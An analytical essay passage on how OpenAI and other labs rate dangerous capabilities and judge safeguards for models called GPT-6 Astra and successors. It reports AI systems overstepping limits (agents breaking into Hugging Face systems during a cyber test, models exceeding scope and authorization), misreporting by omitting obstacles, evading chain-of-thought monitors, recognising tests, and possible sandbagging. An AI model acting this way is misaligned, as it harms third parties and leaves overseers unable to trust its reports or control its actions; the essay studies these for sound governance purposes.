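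An average of 100% and 38% would be of little use to OpenAI here. The Critical cut-off concerns what a model can do, so a few verified successes count for more than many failures. But the definition also refers to "many" well-protected systems, and the expert-led tests covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge how far those successes would generalise and chose the more cautious answer.

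Astra scored lower on self-improvement. In one test, it fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, below the preset score for High. With so few bugs, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%, so chance could easily determine whether a borderline model reaches that score.

### Whether the safeguards were good enough

A Critical rating doesn't prevent a release if OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient. Its staff first list the plausible ways the model could cause severe harm. They then match safeguards to each one, decide how to measure whether the safeguards work, and set a level the safeguards must reach.

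Astra had two main routes to harm. An attacker could misuse the model, or the model could attack a system without anyone asking it to. OpenAI requires at least one well-supported claim for every plausible known route. For misuse, the company could claim that the model refuses harmful requests even under attack, that monitoring catches attackers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Good monitoring can therefore make up for weak refusals, but even excellent protection against misuse can't make up for a model that attacks systems on its own initiative.

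OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. This is one reason OpenAI adds other safeguards, such as classifiers that look for signs of misuse. *Path to Astra* doesn't give a pass mark for refusals, so readers can't tell how close Astra came to failing.

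To test the second route, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. The idea came from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

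One result was worse for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released Astra anyway, noting that these findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall to break safety restrictions.

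Here a good result compensated for a bad one, but by judgement rather than by formula. Monitoring is supposed to catch the model when its good behaviour fails. The weakness in the argument is that both protections could fail together if Astra behaved well partly because it recognised the tests and can also hide its reasoning.

OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers got them, while ordinary users got the model with strict cyber safeguards. The company planned to extend the functions to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI made separate decisions about different releases of one model, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. The Critical rating therefore limited how OpenAI could release Astra but did not prevent its release.

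### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. Leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms, so they aren't independent of the people they advise. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. For Astra, the group made its recommendation after an internal report on the safeguards, and leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient.

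Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a model rated Critical until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, the company paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It delayed a larger training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

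On 1 September, OpenAI announced both that Astra had reached the Critical cut-off and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The prospect of a Critical rating had already led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. But because OpenAI announced the two findings together, outsiders had no time to check whether the company had stopped after a publicly confirmed Critical rating.

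### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back for its conduct

Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain also mentioned how the model described its work to users.

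The model had become less likely to give up when a task became difficult, a tendency Jain called "laziness". Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. A model that always looks for a way round obstacles may also try to get round restrictions.

A composite score could easily have hidden the problem. Suppose the old model exceeds its authority in 2% of tasks and gives up too early in 20%, while the new one does so in 4% and 10%. In a weighted average of these failure rates, the new model looks better unless exceeding its authority gets more than 83% of the weight. A separate limit of 3% on that failure would block the new model regardless of the weights.

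OpenAI seems to have treated staying within scope in this way, so that a reduction in laziness could not make up for falling short on it. But CBS News gives no scores or cut-off, so we can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would still have held it back if the reduction in laziness had been larger.

### GPT-6.2 Astra: released with some worse results

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. For biology, the card separates the tests used for the High rating from those used for the Critical rating, and lists a third group as "additional informational assessments". The name suggests that the third group provides background and does not determine the rating. In a composite score, that would be close to giving those tests a weight of zero.

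The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the ratings in his review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

Separate ratings for the three areas show when a model needs safeguards, but an average can hide this. If we count Critical as 2, High as 1 and anything lower as 0, GPT-6.2 Sol averages 1, the same as a model rated High in all three areas. But only Sol would need safeguards during development as well as before release.

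GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model that OpenAI released to the public after rating it High in self-improvement. The 2025 framework's specific guideline for that rating lists only security controls, which protect the model from theft and tampering. For a High rating in cybersecurity, the framework also calls for safeguards against misuse and, when OpenAI uses the model widely within the company, against the model's own misbehaviour.

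Several safety results were worse than before. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the models would refuse. According to Mowshowitz, this solved only part of the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

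OpenAI doesn't require a new model to be at least as safe as the last one on every measure. It said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of problems with how honestly the model reported on completed work, yet it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra at something similar. These decisions may be consistent, because the decline may have been small or GPT-6.1 may have failed mainly on scope. Readers can't check whether they are consistent without a published limit.

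Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks a new model with unchanged scores is probably less safe than the old one. This is another case of shared error. His argument is plausible for tests that models can recognise, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

A day after the card, OpenAI described some changes to its process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. Good behaviour and limits on the surrounding system become more important as more people get access, and a fixed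 set of weights for the safety tests would not reflect this change.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI says its reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as of early 2025. Both companies first assess how dangerous a model could be, then whether the safeguards are adequate for that danger.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate "critical capability levels" for risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company also sets an alert threshold for its tests, intended to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case before making the model generally available. Under this framework too, a good result on one risk does not offset a bad result on another.

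### Relative and bottleneck assessments

Developers often compare a new model with one they have already assessed, because testing every model from scratch would be slow. The Frontier Model Forum's relative assessment, described in the previous section, works this way. OpenAI's framework similarly applies to a new release only if the release could plausibly reach a cut-off whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't cover. A smaller model made from one that was below the High cut-off usually needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly.

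A comparison between models is valid only if they are released in similar ways. OpenAI therefore reconsiders an existing model if it plans to publish the model's weights, let customers retrain it or add major new features.

The Forum also describes bottleneck assessments, which concentrate on the steps that stop most people from causing the harm. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons, for example, cover five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. Suppose a novice has a 90% chance of getting through each of four stages but only a 10% chance at the fifth. The chance of completing all five is

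$$0.9^4 \times 0.1 = 6.6\%.$$

One model raises the chance of success at each of the four easy stages to 100%, which brings the overall chance to 10%. Another leaves those stages unchanged but raises the hard one to 50%, which brings the overall chance to 33%. The average chance per stage rises by eight percentage points in both cases, so an equally weighted composite gives both models the same score. A bottleneck assessment would show that the second model poses the greater risk.

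If a model gives no help with a step that an attacker can't otherwise complete, the developer has a good argument that the model adds little risk, even if it does well on everything else. But the developer has to identify that step correctly. If an attacker can hire somebody to do it or use a different tool, the model's help with the remaining steps matters.

According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI consulted 25 specialists at a two-day workshop to improve its list of bottlenecks for the Critical level in biology. The list includes designing something new, help with laboratory work, and laboratory automation. Experts therefore influence the result by deciding which tests matter, even if nobody asks them for numerical weights.

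### Where composite scores are used

System cards track the pace of progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The GPT-6.2 card includes an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index", which Mowshowitz covers right after the three areas with cut-offs.

OpenAI's Critical cut-off for self-improvement is partly about speed. A model reaches it if it causes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. To apply this definition, OpenAI needs a way to measure a generation of progress. A composite score suits this purpose because a single benchmark would be too narrow.

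Noise makes a speed-up hard to measure over a short period, which is a good reason to require several months of evidence. Suppose a generation is worth six points on the index and used to take 20 weeks. A fivefold speed-up would cut that to four weeks. If each model's index value has an independent margin of error of two points, the gain over those four weeks is six points, give or take 2.8, so the true speed-up could be anywhere from 2.6 to 7.4 times. After 16 weeks at the same pace, the range would narrow to between 4.4 and 5.6.

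However, a faster rise doesn't show what caused it. More researchers or computing power could have the same effect as a model that helps with the research. The index also can't replace the cut-offs for biology and cybersecurity.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, ranks models by a composite score for general capability but assesses each risk separately against a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which is the limit of what the laboratory considers tolerable. None of the models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none reached it for cyberattacks. The models are now old, but these results show why a model's capability ranking can't replace separate risk assessments.

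### What the EU's Code requires

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to define their own levels of risk for each of its four main dangers, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The levels must be measurable and based on capabilities, although a company can add a model's tendencies or estimates of harm. At least one level must be higher than any the model has reached.

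The company then has to explain how it uses these levels to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It may continue to develop or sell the model only if they all are. Otherwise, it has to take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

The requirement to consider overall risk matters because separate cut-offs don't limit the total. Suppose a company accepts a 1% chance of a serious accident from each of four independent dangers. A model at all four limits has a 3.9% chance of causing at least one. The Code doesn't provide a formula for combining the risks, so each company has to justify its own method.

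The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that attackers find a way round the safeguards. For example, a company might decide that a model needs new safeguards if it can complete 50% of a set of simulated attacks. If better testing methods have raised earlier scores by up to ten points, and the company expects later updates to add another five, it should add the safeguards at 35%. Such a margin helps against the shared errors discussed earlier only if the company has a reasonable idea of how large they could be.

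OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit the Code and a Californian law. It covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework* has no cut-off for persuasion. It also acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. A model could therefore be below every cut-off in one framework and still need attention under the other.

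### Fixed rules or judgement

The main argument for fixed rules is that companies have a strong incentive to release their models. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertises that its new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. The leaders who decide whether such a model is safe are also responsible for the company's success. Setting a numerical limit before they see the results makes it harder for them to persuade themselves that a bad result is acceptable.

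Many of OpenAI's rules leave room for interpretation, such as whether a model gives "meaningful" help or whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It can do this only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions prevent OpenAI from copying the least careful company, but its standard could still fall step by step if competitors kept lowering theirs.

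The case for human judgement is that a score can be wrong in ways nobody foresaw when setting the limit. A perfect result on ExploitBench could have come from training data, and people had to notice this and design a new test. A score can also understate what a model can do. If a model deliberately does badly on a capability test, a rule based only on the score would allow its release. OpenAI's framework tells staff to find a way round such behaviour, or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's capability.

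Developers can also use their judgement to stop a release when no published rule requires it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had not announced in advance a limit on how often a model may exceed its authority. A company that followed only its published capability cut-offs might have released the model.

The three Astra decisions give some support to each side. OpenAI used its discretion cautiously when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and held back GPT-6.1. It also used that discretion to accept weaker monitoring in GPT-6 Astra and several worse results in GPT-6.2. Some of those choices may have been right, but the published evidence doesn't show what OpenAI would have considered unacceptable.

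A company can keep some discretion and still make its decisions easier to check. Before testing, it could publish the rate of unauthorised actions that would stop a release, and afterwards the measured rate and the reasons for any exception. Reviewers could still stop a model that is within the limit, but releasing one above it would need approval from someone outside the company's management.
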